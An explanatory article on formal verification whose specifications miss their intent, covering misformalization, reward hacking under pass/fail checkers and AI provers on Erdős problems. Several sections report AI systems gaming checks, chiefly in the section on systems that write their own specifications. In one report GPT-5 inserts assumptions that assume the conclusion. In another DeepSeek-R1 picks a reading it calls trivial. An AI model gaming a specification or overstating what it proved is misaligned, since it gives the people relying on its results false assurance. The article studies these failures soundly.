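# Formally verified outputs that satisfy a mistaken specification

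## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses computer-checked proof to establish that a theorem, program or design meets an exactly stated requirement, called the specification. The intent is what the people who asked for the work wanted, usually expressed in ordinary language. A computer can determine whether an output meets its specification, but not whether the specification matches the intent, because the intent is not a formal object. A program can therefore be proved to meet its specification and still not do what those people wanted.

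A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs, and which checks them mechanically. AI developers mostly use one named Lean, together with Mathlib, its community library of mathematics. Lean's kernel is a small component that only checks fully written-out proofs. Lean also has a lot of automation, but the kernel checks everything the automation produces, so a bug there does not let a false theorem through. The same holds for errors made by a prover, meaning any program or AI system that searches for proofs of given statements. As the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if the prover hallucinates, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the prover has to try again.

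A model checker works on systems that keep running, such as a traffic-light controller at a crossroads. It takes a model of the system and tests whether every behaviour of that model satisfies a formal property. Engineers usually write the property in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always or eventually. If the property is only that the two roads never have a green light at the same time, a controller that keeps all the lights red forever will pass, even though it never lets traffic through.

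### From request to reported result

Suppose someone asks an AI system in English for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that it works. A person or a model translates the request into a formal specification. A prover searches for a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The kernel checks the proof and returns pass or fail. Then somebody reports the result, perhaps as "a verified sorting routine".

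*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes much the same steps for the problem collections used to test AI provers, and marks the kernel's check as the "trust boundary". That check is the only step that gives mathematical certainty, and it establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. The steps before and after it need some other kind of assurance. The English request can itself be wrong. One problem in the paper's audit gave the general solution of an equation with two variables swapped, an error that careful translation could not have fixed. The paper places most defects in the translation from English into Lean. After the check, the report of the result can claim more than the kernel checked.

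A person may need to read very little of a formal proof to know what it establishes. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for n greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, while Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines in eleven days. Many of the intermediate theorems are restricted versions of famous results, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion. The final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a badly chosen definition halfway through the proof cannot change its meaning. The team then checked the statement and the proof separately. One tool confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matched the one in a reference file, and replayed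 the proof through Lean's kernel. An independent reimplementation of the kernel also accepted the proof.

A pass also leaves open whether an accompanying prose proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish getting Lean to accept some proof of a fixed statement from translating a whole mathematical text faithfully. An AI system doing only the former can depart from the written argument wherever that argument fails to compile. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This mismatch does not undermine the theorem, because OpenAI proved a statement that other people had already written for *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of more than 7,500 mathematical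 statements in Lean, and changed only things like imports and notation. Readers can therefore rely on the kernel for the theorem, but they have to check any step of the prose proof they want to reuse.

### The sorting program

For the sorting request, a natural first attempt at a specification is "the output is in order", meaning that the output list b₁, …, bₘ satisfies bᵢ ≤ bⱼ whenever i < j. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, since an empty list has no two entries out of order. The proof is about one line long and correct. The empty list is an unintended solution because it satisfies the specification but not the intent.

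The repair is to add that the output is a rearrangement of the input, so that every value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. It is easy to get this slightly wrong. "The same values appear in both lists" sounds equivalent, but it permits a program that throws away duplicates. For the input [3, 1, 3], four candidate outputs fare as follows:

| Output | In order | Same values appear | Rearrangement of the input |
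|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

For any list of numbers, exactly one output is both in order and a rearrangement of the input. Every program that meets the repaired specification therefore returns the same answer, however its code is written.

Even so, the specification leaves out some things a user might care about. It puts no limit on running time. Some proof methods establish only that the output is correct if the program finishes, so a program that loops forever also passes under those methods. If the list holds customer records sorted by surname, two customers named Smith may come out in either order. Whether any of this is a defect depends on what the user wanted.

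### How a specification can miss the intent

A specification is faithful when it means the same as the request it encodes. *Formal Conjectures* calls an unfaithful mathematical statement a misformalization. Some unfaithful specifications do more damage than others.

A specification that requires only that a sorting function's output be in order is too weak, because a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it. The kernel accepts a proof about that function just as it accepts one about a correct sort, so the person relying on the proof gets false assurance without any warning. Formal mathematical statements go wrong in the same way when a translator drops part of the question. In one problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, the original required a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but the Lean version contained only the inequality, so a prover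 could solve it without finding those cases.

A specification that requires too much has the opposite effect and rejects good programs. Suppose it requires each entry of the output to be strictly larger than the one before. No rearrangement of [3, 1, 3] satisfies this, so no program meets the specification and a correct sort fails. A milder excess, such as requiring records with equal surnames to keep their original order when nobody cares, rejects only some good programs. In mathematics, the usual symptom is a false statement. The problem with the swapped variables also had a fault of this kind. The Lean version omitted how one of its variables, u, depended on the others, so it required the solution formula to hold for every value of u. These errors at least tend to be noticed, because the search for a proof fails, but they waste effort. Worse, if a prover refutes the formal statement, a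 careless reader may think that the original conjecture has been disproved.

Some specifications describe a different problem from the one the user wants solved. A program that sorts numbers as text puts 10 before 9, but it can still come with a valid proof that its output is the input rearranged in alphabetical order. A statement's name doesn't guarantee that it has the intended meaning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it after the Riemann hypothesis, even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis.

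The remaining case is the vacuous specification, which is true for a trivial reason. Program specifications usually have a precondition, which is what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which is what it must guarantee about its output. Suppose the sorting program is meant only for lists without duplicates, and someone writes the precondition as "aᵢ ≠ aⱼ for all i and j", forgetting to add that i and j must differ. When i equals j, the condition requires an entry to differ from itself, so only the empty list satisfies it, and the program may do anything with every other input. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found nearly the same mistake in a Lean problem about repeating sequences. The translator wanted N to be the smallest period and so required that no smaller number be a period, but zero is trivially a period of any sequence. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each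 other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, described the extreme case, a specification logically equivalent to "true", which every program can be proved to meet in a single step of inference.

Vacuity can be called an extreme form of weakness, since the proof gives no assurance to the person relying on it, but it needs a different repair. When a statement has lost a requirement, the requirement needs to be put back. Adding requirements to the conclusion does not help a statement with an impossible condition, because the condition itself needs to be corrected.

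### Wrong specification, false assumption, faulty checker

A verified program can misbehave even when its specification correctly expresses the intent. If the sorting program meets the repaired specification but another program writes to the same memory while it runs, the list can come out scrambled. The proof is valid, but it assumes that nothing else will modify the list.

John McCarthy (1989), a founder of AI research, distinguished two specifications for a program that clears aircraft to land in his draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. The first relates the program's inputs to its outputs, requiring it to clear an aircraft only after the previous one has landed and left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second requires that the aircraft land safely, which depends on the sensors, the radio, the obedience of the pilots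 and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. A proof can connect the two specifications if someone supplies a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, but that theory is a further assumption and can be false.

Recent software proofs rely on assumptions of the same type. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents Claude's proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes their scope. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, when it starts from one of 239 chosen entry points, on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled processor and Linux environment. An assumption fails if the real environment differs from the model. The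 proofs don't cover whether a library's answers are correct, so a proof can hold, with no failed assumption, for a library that returns wrong answers without crashing, such as a sorting program that always returns the empty list.

The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the assumptions listed by the developers of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. These assumptions fall into different categories. The translation of the official processor manual into Lean is part of the specification. The bus that connects the verified parts, whose correctness was assumed in the proofs, is part of the surroundings. The correctness of Lean's kernel is an assumption about the checker.

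A proof checker is a program, and a bug in it could make it accept an invalid proof. Keeping the kernel small and checking the same proof with several independently written kernels makes this unlikely, but neither precaution guards against a wrong specification or a false assumption.

### The critiques of 1979 and 1988

Computer scientists argued over most of this decades before AI systems wrote proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) are best known for their sociological argument, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, retelling and reusing its proof, and that nobody will ever do this with 20,000 lines of program verification. They also made the logical objection that going from an informal requirement to a formal program involves a transition that "must necessarily be informal". They added that a proof has value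 only if people derive the program and the specification independently, whereas in practice developers adjust each to fit the other. Real specifications are also long and peculiar, unlike the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railway, which used more than 3,000 pay rates.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but contrasted sensible engineering without verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he conceded that there had been quite a few such supporters.

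The philosopher Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that deduction can verify an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee how a program will behave, because a program is a causal model that runs on a physical machine. Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* that an absolute guarantee had never been the goal and that Fetzer was attacking a parody. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra, two leading figures in the field, had written as if it were the goal. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee performance. By then the two sides seem to have disagreed less about what a proof establishes than about who had claimed that it establishes more. McCarthy, who rejected the conclusions of both critiques, thought that a proof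 about a program acting in the world was ordinary applied mathematics, with the usual problems of that field.

De Millo and colleagues also predicted that for any real-life program the message from an automatic verifier "will never read 'VERIFIED.'" Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries show that this prediction was wrong, and machine checking has largely replaced the human readers they thought proofs needed. Their logical objection still stands. People still have to read a specification and agree on what it means, as Mathlib's maintainers do for famous conjectures. Kleppmann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty will move to defining the specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about verification and considers it mainstream already, but hearing that a system has been formally verified does not make him confident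 that it is correct, because people use "formally verified" to mean so many different things.

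## Why stronger search finds solutions that miss the intent

A prover searches for an output that satisfies the specification, because that is all the checker tests. Suppose a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, as does every correct sort, but only the correct sorts satisfy the intent. The checker accepts both kinds of program, so which one the search returns depends on something other than the specification.

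A stronger search can find an unintended solution only if S, the set of outputs that satisfy the specification, includes outputs outside I, the set of intended outputs. If the specification is only too strict, S lies inside I, so every solution the search finds is an intended one. If the two sets are the same, a stronger search is better.

The search must also be able to reach the unintended output. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on training AI models with unreliable checks, notes that when a check wrongly accepts some type of output, a model can exploit the error only if it can produce whatever triggers it. Unintended outputs are often easy to reach because they skip work that the intent requires. *Sage* (2026) gives the example of asking whether some integer has a property P. A translator who doesn't know the answer may write the neutral statement "either such an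 integer exists or none does". That is true of every property, so a prover can prove it in one step without finding out which half holds. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trick for the problem "find all real x such that x² = 4". If the formal version leaves a blank for the answer, a prover can fill it with "the set of x such that x² = 4", and Lean accepts this.

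Omitting one rule can make a check wrong about many outputs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an exact automatic check built from a set of rules. A version with one rule missing gave the wrong decision in about 10% of the 124,416 possible cases.

Search can turn a gap between the specification and the intent into unintended solutions in four ways. A prover can work through many statements and pick out the faulty ones. A search can generate many candidates for one specification and keep the one with the best score. Developers can train a model on the checker's verdicts. A system can also write the specification that it then satisfies.

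### One prover, many statements

Suppose a developer gives a prover 1,000 formal statements, of which 30 have an unintended shortcut and 970 are faithful and hard. A weak prover that finds 10% of the shortcuts and proves 0.1% of the faithful statements succeeds on about 3 statements with shortcuts and 1 faithful statement. A stronger prover that finds 90% of the shortcuts and proves 2% of the faithful statements succeeds on 27 and about 19, so 58% of its successes miss the intent. An even stronger prover that finds every shortcut and proves half of the faithful statements succeeds on 30 and 485, and the share drops to about 6%. The table adds a prover between the first two. The counts are averages, so they may not be whole numbers.

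| Shortcuts found | Faithful statements proved | Unintended successes | Intended successes | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 3 | 0.97 | 76% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 18 | 1.94 | 90% |
| 90% | 2% | 27 | 19.4 | 58% |
| 100% | 50% | 30 | 485 | 6% |

The number of unintended successes rises with every row of the table, while their share of all successes rises and then falls. If a is the fraction of shortcuts that the prover finds and b is the fraction of faithful statements that it proves, the ratio of unintended to intended successes is (30/970) × (a/b). The share therefore rises only when a grows by a larger factor than b. Since a cannot exceed 100%, a prover that already finds nearly all the shortcuts can only improve by proving more faithful statements, which lowers the share. For a prover that finds every shortcut, the share never falls below 3%, because 3% of the statements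 are faulty.

Stronger search therefore increases the number of unintended successes, provided that the stronger prover still finds the shortcuts that the weaker one found. It increases their share of all successes only while the number of shortcuts found grows faster, in proportion, than the number of real proofs. That is most likely when the faithful statements are very hard, as open research conjectures are. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a strong prover on 236 targets listed as open in *Formal Conjectures* and settled eight of them. Their system also exposed several misformalizations by finding short disproofs, including one of a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run provers over the whole collection and report that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly reveals misformalizations.

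A statement that has lost a hypothesis is often false. If only proofs count as successes, the prover never solves such a statement, and the results are unaffected. But if disproofs count too, as they did for Moalla and colleagues, the prover can succeed by disproving the faulty statement without solving the intended problem. The 30 in the example therefore depends on what the developer accepts as a success as well as on the translations. It will usually be smaller than the number of unfaithful statements, since many errors make a problem harder or just different.

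A system that solves an unintended version of a problem may also be able to solve the intended one. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their agent solved two of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems under an unintended reading of "density". It then solved the corrected versions too.

### One specification, many candidates

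Now suppose there is a single specification, and the search collects many candidates that satisfy it and returns the one with the best score for length or speed. Suppose also that one passing candidate in 1,000 is unintended but scores better than every intended one. The search then returns an unintended candidate whenever it finds one. The chance of finding at least one among n independent passing candidates is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99% for 5,000.

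There is nothing foolish about the score in this example, since people do want fast programs. The trouble is that work left undone usually saves time and code. Under the weak sorting specification, the program that returns an empty list is both shorter and faster than any real sort, so a search for the shortest or fastest verified program will settle on it if it ever generates it. (Quantilizers, a proposed kind of optimizer that picks at random from the high-scoring candidates, are meant to weaken this effect.)

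The result is different if the search has no score and returns the first candidate that passes. Suppose each try by a fixed generator yields an intended solution with probability c and an unintended one with probability h, and otherwise fails. The first candidate to pass is then unintended with probability h/(c + h), however many tries it took. In the example this stays at 1 in 1,000. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues in the same way that retrying until a program passes its unit tests cannot lower the probability that a passing program is wrong. In the paper's experiments, allowing more tries across a set of programming tasks raised the proportion of wrong programs among those that passed, even though the ratio of h to c on each task stayed the same. This happened because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts,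 which left the hard ones, where h is large compared with c.

Stroebl and colleagues list proof checkers separately from unit tests, as "oracle" verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. That is correct if the answer is a proof of the given statement. But if the specification is faulty, a proof checker can accept a solution that misses the intent, just as unit tests can.

### Training that rewards passing

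AI developers also use checkers during training, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each output, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that pass. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) calls these rewards "perfectly accurate" and contrasts them with learned reward models, which are open to reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards without doing the real task. Although the checker gives no reward for an invalid proof, it rewards every member of S. Lin and colleagues say that the trick of answering "x² = 4" with its own condition causes reward hacking in training. They blocked it in their own prover by allowing new answers only if they are whole numbers or finite decimals.

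It might seem obvious that such training favours unintended solutions, but a standard result points the other way. Training often maximizes the pass rate minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. As Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain, the best possible model under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(r/β),

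where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any one prompt, every passing output gets the same boost. If 1 in 1,000 of the passing outputs was unintended before training, 1 in 1,000 still is afterwards, just as when a search returns the first candidate that passes.

Training in practice departs from this ideal, mainly because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues studied the effect in a model with about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible answer. The model had to solve 64 problems, each multiplying two single digits. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. In the original model, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when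 each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When one wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the figure after training was 16%, a change within the margin of error, but at the next higher learning rate it rose by about 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer.

Rewarding a model for an answer on one problem makes it more likely to give that answer on other problems. If the checker rejects the answer there, the penalty makes the model less likely to give it on any problem. Training therefore reinforces only the wrong answers that the checker accepts on many problems.

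If this carries over to provers, a translation error that recurs throughout a training set, such as a blank that always lets the prover restate the question, will do more damage than the same number of unrelated errors. It also matters which errors a developer fixes. In the multiplication task, two repairs that removed the same number of wrong acceptances led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. The experiment is tiny, however, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real prover.

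Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training makes a model worse at the real task even as its reward rises. They assume that the checker accepts every correct output. Let p be the fraction of outputs that pass and q the unintended share among those, so that a fraction p(1 − q) is correct. Writing p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q change during training, correctness falls whenever

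p·q′ > (1 − q)·p′.

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of passing outputs is unintended, and the right side is the correctness gained because more outputs pass. For example, suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the unintended share of those passing outputs rises from 10% to 30%. The fraction of all outputs that are correct then falls from 45% to 42%, but the developer sees only the higher pass rate.

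Moya and colleagues also proved that no analysis of the training record can reveal whether the passing outputs match the intent. The record contains the prompts, the outputs and the checker's verdicts, and it would be the same if every passing output were correct, so somebody has to compare at least some outputs with the intent. They found that using labels from such audits to correct the training reduced the number of unintended outputs and increased the number of correct ones, including in a language model.

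There is some evidence that exact checks don't prevent this divergence in practice. *Checking the Checkers* reports a case in which the reward from a deterministic logic checker began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250 of training. In another case, which used a pass/fail judge, 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

### A system that writes its own specification

When the same system writes the specification and satisfies it, it searches over pairs of specifications and outputs. The easiest pair to find has a specification that requires almost nothing. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis complained that human developers adjust the program and the specification to fit each other, and an automated pipeline can do the same much faster.

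This can happen even if no part of the pipeline is designed to favor easy specifications. Suppose the 1,000 statements in the first example are all translations of a single problem, and 30 of them have a shortcut. The pipeline draws a translation at random, has the stronger prover try it once, and draws another if that fails. Each draw has a 2.7% chance of an unintended success (3% × 90%) and a 1.9% chance of an intended one (97% × 2%). The first success is therefore unintended 58% of the time, even though 97% of the translations are faithful. A developer who discards every translation the prover fails on, assuming the translation is wrong, is following the same procedure by hand.

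Some translations are trivial to prove. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests translators on mathematical reasoning with inserted errors. In one case, the text gave the length of a line segment as 12 units instead of 13. The translator left out the points and the distance formula and produced the statement 12 = 12, which Lean accepts.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) defines "formalization gaming" as translation errors that make a proof possible where a faithful translation would not have allowed one. The definition depends only on the outcome, not on whether the model intended to cheat. The paper tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 logic problems written in English. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, the paper found no systematic gaming, and both models usually reported failure when they had no honest proof, even with prompts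 designed to encourage gaming.

Results were worse when Kim and colleagues separated the two steps, having each model translate a problem first and then prove the fixed translation. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added assumptions during the second step that were not in its translation, and more than half of these assumed the conclusion. This tended to happen after failed proof attempts. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the translation, but it made convenient errors while writing it. On one problem it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading "would make the theorem trivial", and then used that reading. Comparing the two steps reveals GPT-5's additions, but DeepSeek-R1's translations stayed the same across both steps and passed the researchers' checks. The absence of systematic gaming in the first setup is therefore mildly reassuring at best, since those checks could have missed errors there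 too.

### Goodhart's law and pass/fail checks

The usual theoretical account of such failures is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in the data tends to break down when people start using it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most of the theory concerns graded measures, which an optimizer can keep raising. A proof checker gives only a pass or a fail, so it isn't obvious how much of the theory applies.

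*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following Manheim and Garrabrant. The regressional kind arises because a measure tracks the goal imperfectly, as when a basketball team picks its players by height alone. A pass/fail check also tracks the goal imperfectly, but more optimization pressure does not increase the loss, because all passing outputs score the same. For example, the loss stays constant for a search that returns the first passing candidate.

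In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, hard optimization leads outside the range where the measure and the goal used to agree. A pass/fail check has no extreme scores, but the same mechanism applies if the strength of the search takes the place of the score, because a strong search still reaches strange outputs. For example, few people reading a problem about the smallest period of a sequence would think of zero, but a prover may well try it.

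The causal kind occurs when a measure is correlated with the goal but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are longer because they are more informative. Padding an answer makes it longer but no better. Something similar may be happening with formal proofs. A person who spent months on a proof had plenty of time to notice that the statement was wrong, but a prover can produce the same certificate overnight without anyone giving the statement that much attention.

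The last kind is adversarial, where someone or something games the measure. A system that writes its own specification comes closest to this. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to use such strategies, and said its results might not hold for more capable ones.

The most precise theorems about over-optimizing a measure don't apply directly to pass/fail verification. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If an output either passes or fails the check, and either meets or misses the intent, the gap can only be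 −1, 0 or 1, so the distribution has no tail and there is nothing to optimize beyond a pass.

Graded measures still appear in two ways. First, a score for length or speed can rank the candidates that pass. The unintended program is fast because it skips the work, so the gap between score and intent isn't independent noise. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) therefore fits this case better, as it drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. Second, the pass rate in training can rise gradually even though each verdict is a yes or no. This is why Moya and colleagues could apply the ordinary definition of reward hacking to a pass/fail check.

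Underspecification, a related idea from machine learning, applies directly here. It occurs when many different solutions do equally well on the same test, so something outside the test determines which one a developer gets. For a verified program, that could be the generator's tendencies, a preference for short code, or the model's training history.

A pass/fail verdict gives a search little guidance, so designers of provers sometimes add a graded score. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a second model rank unfinished proofs so that their agent could build on the promising ones. On problems the agent failed to solve, the top-ranked proofs often left the whole difficulty in a single unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words. Explicit instructions to the agent did not stop this. Lean does not accept a proof with an unproved lemma, so the misleading ranking wasted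 computing time but produced no false results.

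## What AI systems have done with faulty specifications

An AI system that solves an easier problem than the one people had in mind may have stumbled on a gap in the specification, or it may have sought one. A prover stumbles on a gap when someone gives it a faulty statement and it proves that statement. A system seeks a gap when it changes a statement, or picks a convenient reading of it, because it cannot solve the problem otherwise. Correcting the statement is enough to stop a prover that only stumbles, but a system that seeks gaps may find another. (Some provers have also gained from faults in the checker, which is a different problem because the stated theorem then remains unproved.)

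Most of the documented cases come from problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom started the list in early 2023 for his own use. AI developers now test their systems on it, although many of the problems leave some doubt about what Erdős meant.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent, on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems that *Formal Conjectures* then contained. It resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Some of the statements, which people had written, were easier than intended. The agent could not have made them easier itself, because it could edit only marked parts of each file and a validator checked that it had not tampered with the statement.

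Problem 125 is an example. Let A be the set of non-negative integers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and let B be the same for base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether the set A + B of all sums a + b has positive density. "Density" here could mean natural, lower or upper density. The natural density of a set is the limit of the proportion of integers up to N that belong to it, and does not exist if the proportion does not settle on a single value as N grows. The lower and upper densities always exist, and are the smallest and largest values that the proportion keeps coming close to.

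With natural density, a short argument shows that the answer is no. For infinitely many values of N, a power of 3 and a power of 4 are both approximately N. The largest element of A below N is then 11…1 in base 3, which is about N/2, and the largest element of B below N is about N/3. An element of A below N plus an element of B below N is therefore at most about 5N/6, and every other sum is at least about N, so A + B has almost no elements between 5N/6 and N. If A + B had natural density δ, it would have about 5δN/6 elements up to 5N/6 and about δN up to N. These two counts must be nearly equal, so δ must be 0.

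The argument doesn't prove that the lower density is zero, because a set can have gaps like these and still contain a tenth of the integers up to every large N. After the agent found a proof for natural density, the wording of the problem changed to "lower density". The agent then proved that the lower density is zero, with an inductive argument that uses the near-coincidences between powers of 3 and 4 to thin the set out further.

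The change of wording reversed the answer to part (i) of problem 741, which asks whether every set A for which A + A has positive density can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the agent disproved this for natural density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open. Someone who read only that the agent had "resolved" the problem could not tell whether the answer was yes or no.

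Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare each solved statement with the original conjecture, but the headline figure of nine problems still needs qualification. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. Whether it resolved problem 741 depends on how "density" is read. Problems 12 and 138 remain open, because the agent settled only two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138 that Erdős had also posed. The proofs are correct, but the theorems they establish differ from what was reported.

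Some successes do not depend on a gap of this kind. For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom used 68 conjectures whose Lean statements Bloom had selected or reviewed. When a problem contained several possible questions, he chose the one closest to the problem's spirit, usually the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 within the standard budget and three more in additional attempts.

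AlphaProof Nexus also worked on problem 57 from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two spaces of functions with a quadratic structure are the same. The functions assign a complex number to each element of a group. The agent solved a version with real values, but Green then told the team that he had meant the complex case, which the agent could not immediately solve. A numerical search suggested a counterexample on the group with three elements. People formalized the claim that the counterexample worked, and the agent proved it.

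AlphaProof, the smaller prover that AlphaProof Nexus can call on, exposed a fault in a draft of problem 918. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ points has chromatic number at most ℵ₀, where ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the draft required the subgraphs' chromatic number to be exactly ℵ₀. A 1968 paper includes the words "at most" in some form, but a 1969 paper does not.

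No graph satisfies the draft version. If any ℵ₁ points of such a graph are coloured with ℵ₀ colours, at least one colour must cover ℵ₁ of them, and no line joins any two points of that colour. These ℵ₁ points form a subgraph that needs only one colour, which contradicts the requirement. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, and this led the maintainers to find the ambiguity in the old papers.

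### Erdős problem 124 and Aristotle

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, to prove the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn announced the result on the Lean community's forum (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025) and asked whether it was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was correct, since there seemed to be an issue with it. About three hours after the announcement, Bloom wrote that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

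Both versions start from a list of different bases d, each at least 3, whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each base may contribute one number, a sum of distinct powers of that base. The question is whether these contributions can add up to every sufficiently large integer.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the page that documents the Lean statements, now separates the two versions. In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers start at d⁰, so every base can contribute 1. In the harder version, they start at dᵏ for some k ≥ 1. With the bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, for example, the smallest contributions are 3, 4 and 7, so no sum equals 5 or 6. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

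Two accounts of the case describe different defects, and both are correct. *Formal Conjectures* says that the Lean statement initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, but if the proof never uses it, one can delete the hypothesis and keep the proof, so this translation error did not affect the result. Bloom says that Aristotle solved an easier problem than the one in the original paper. The easier problem came from Erdős, who had published it in two problem collections in 1997.

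Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Either way, Aristotle did not choose the easier version, so the case is better described as a success on a minor question that Erdős did ask than as an exploit.

### Aletheia: the same gap without formal proofs

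Unintended readings are also common when an AI system writes its proofs in English. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia checks its own arguments in ordinary language, and this left 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded them. Twelve were too ambiguous to call, and the other 200 divided as follows:

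| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

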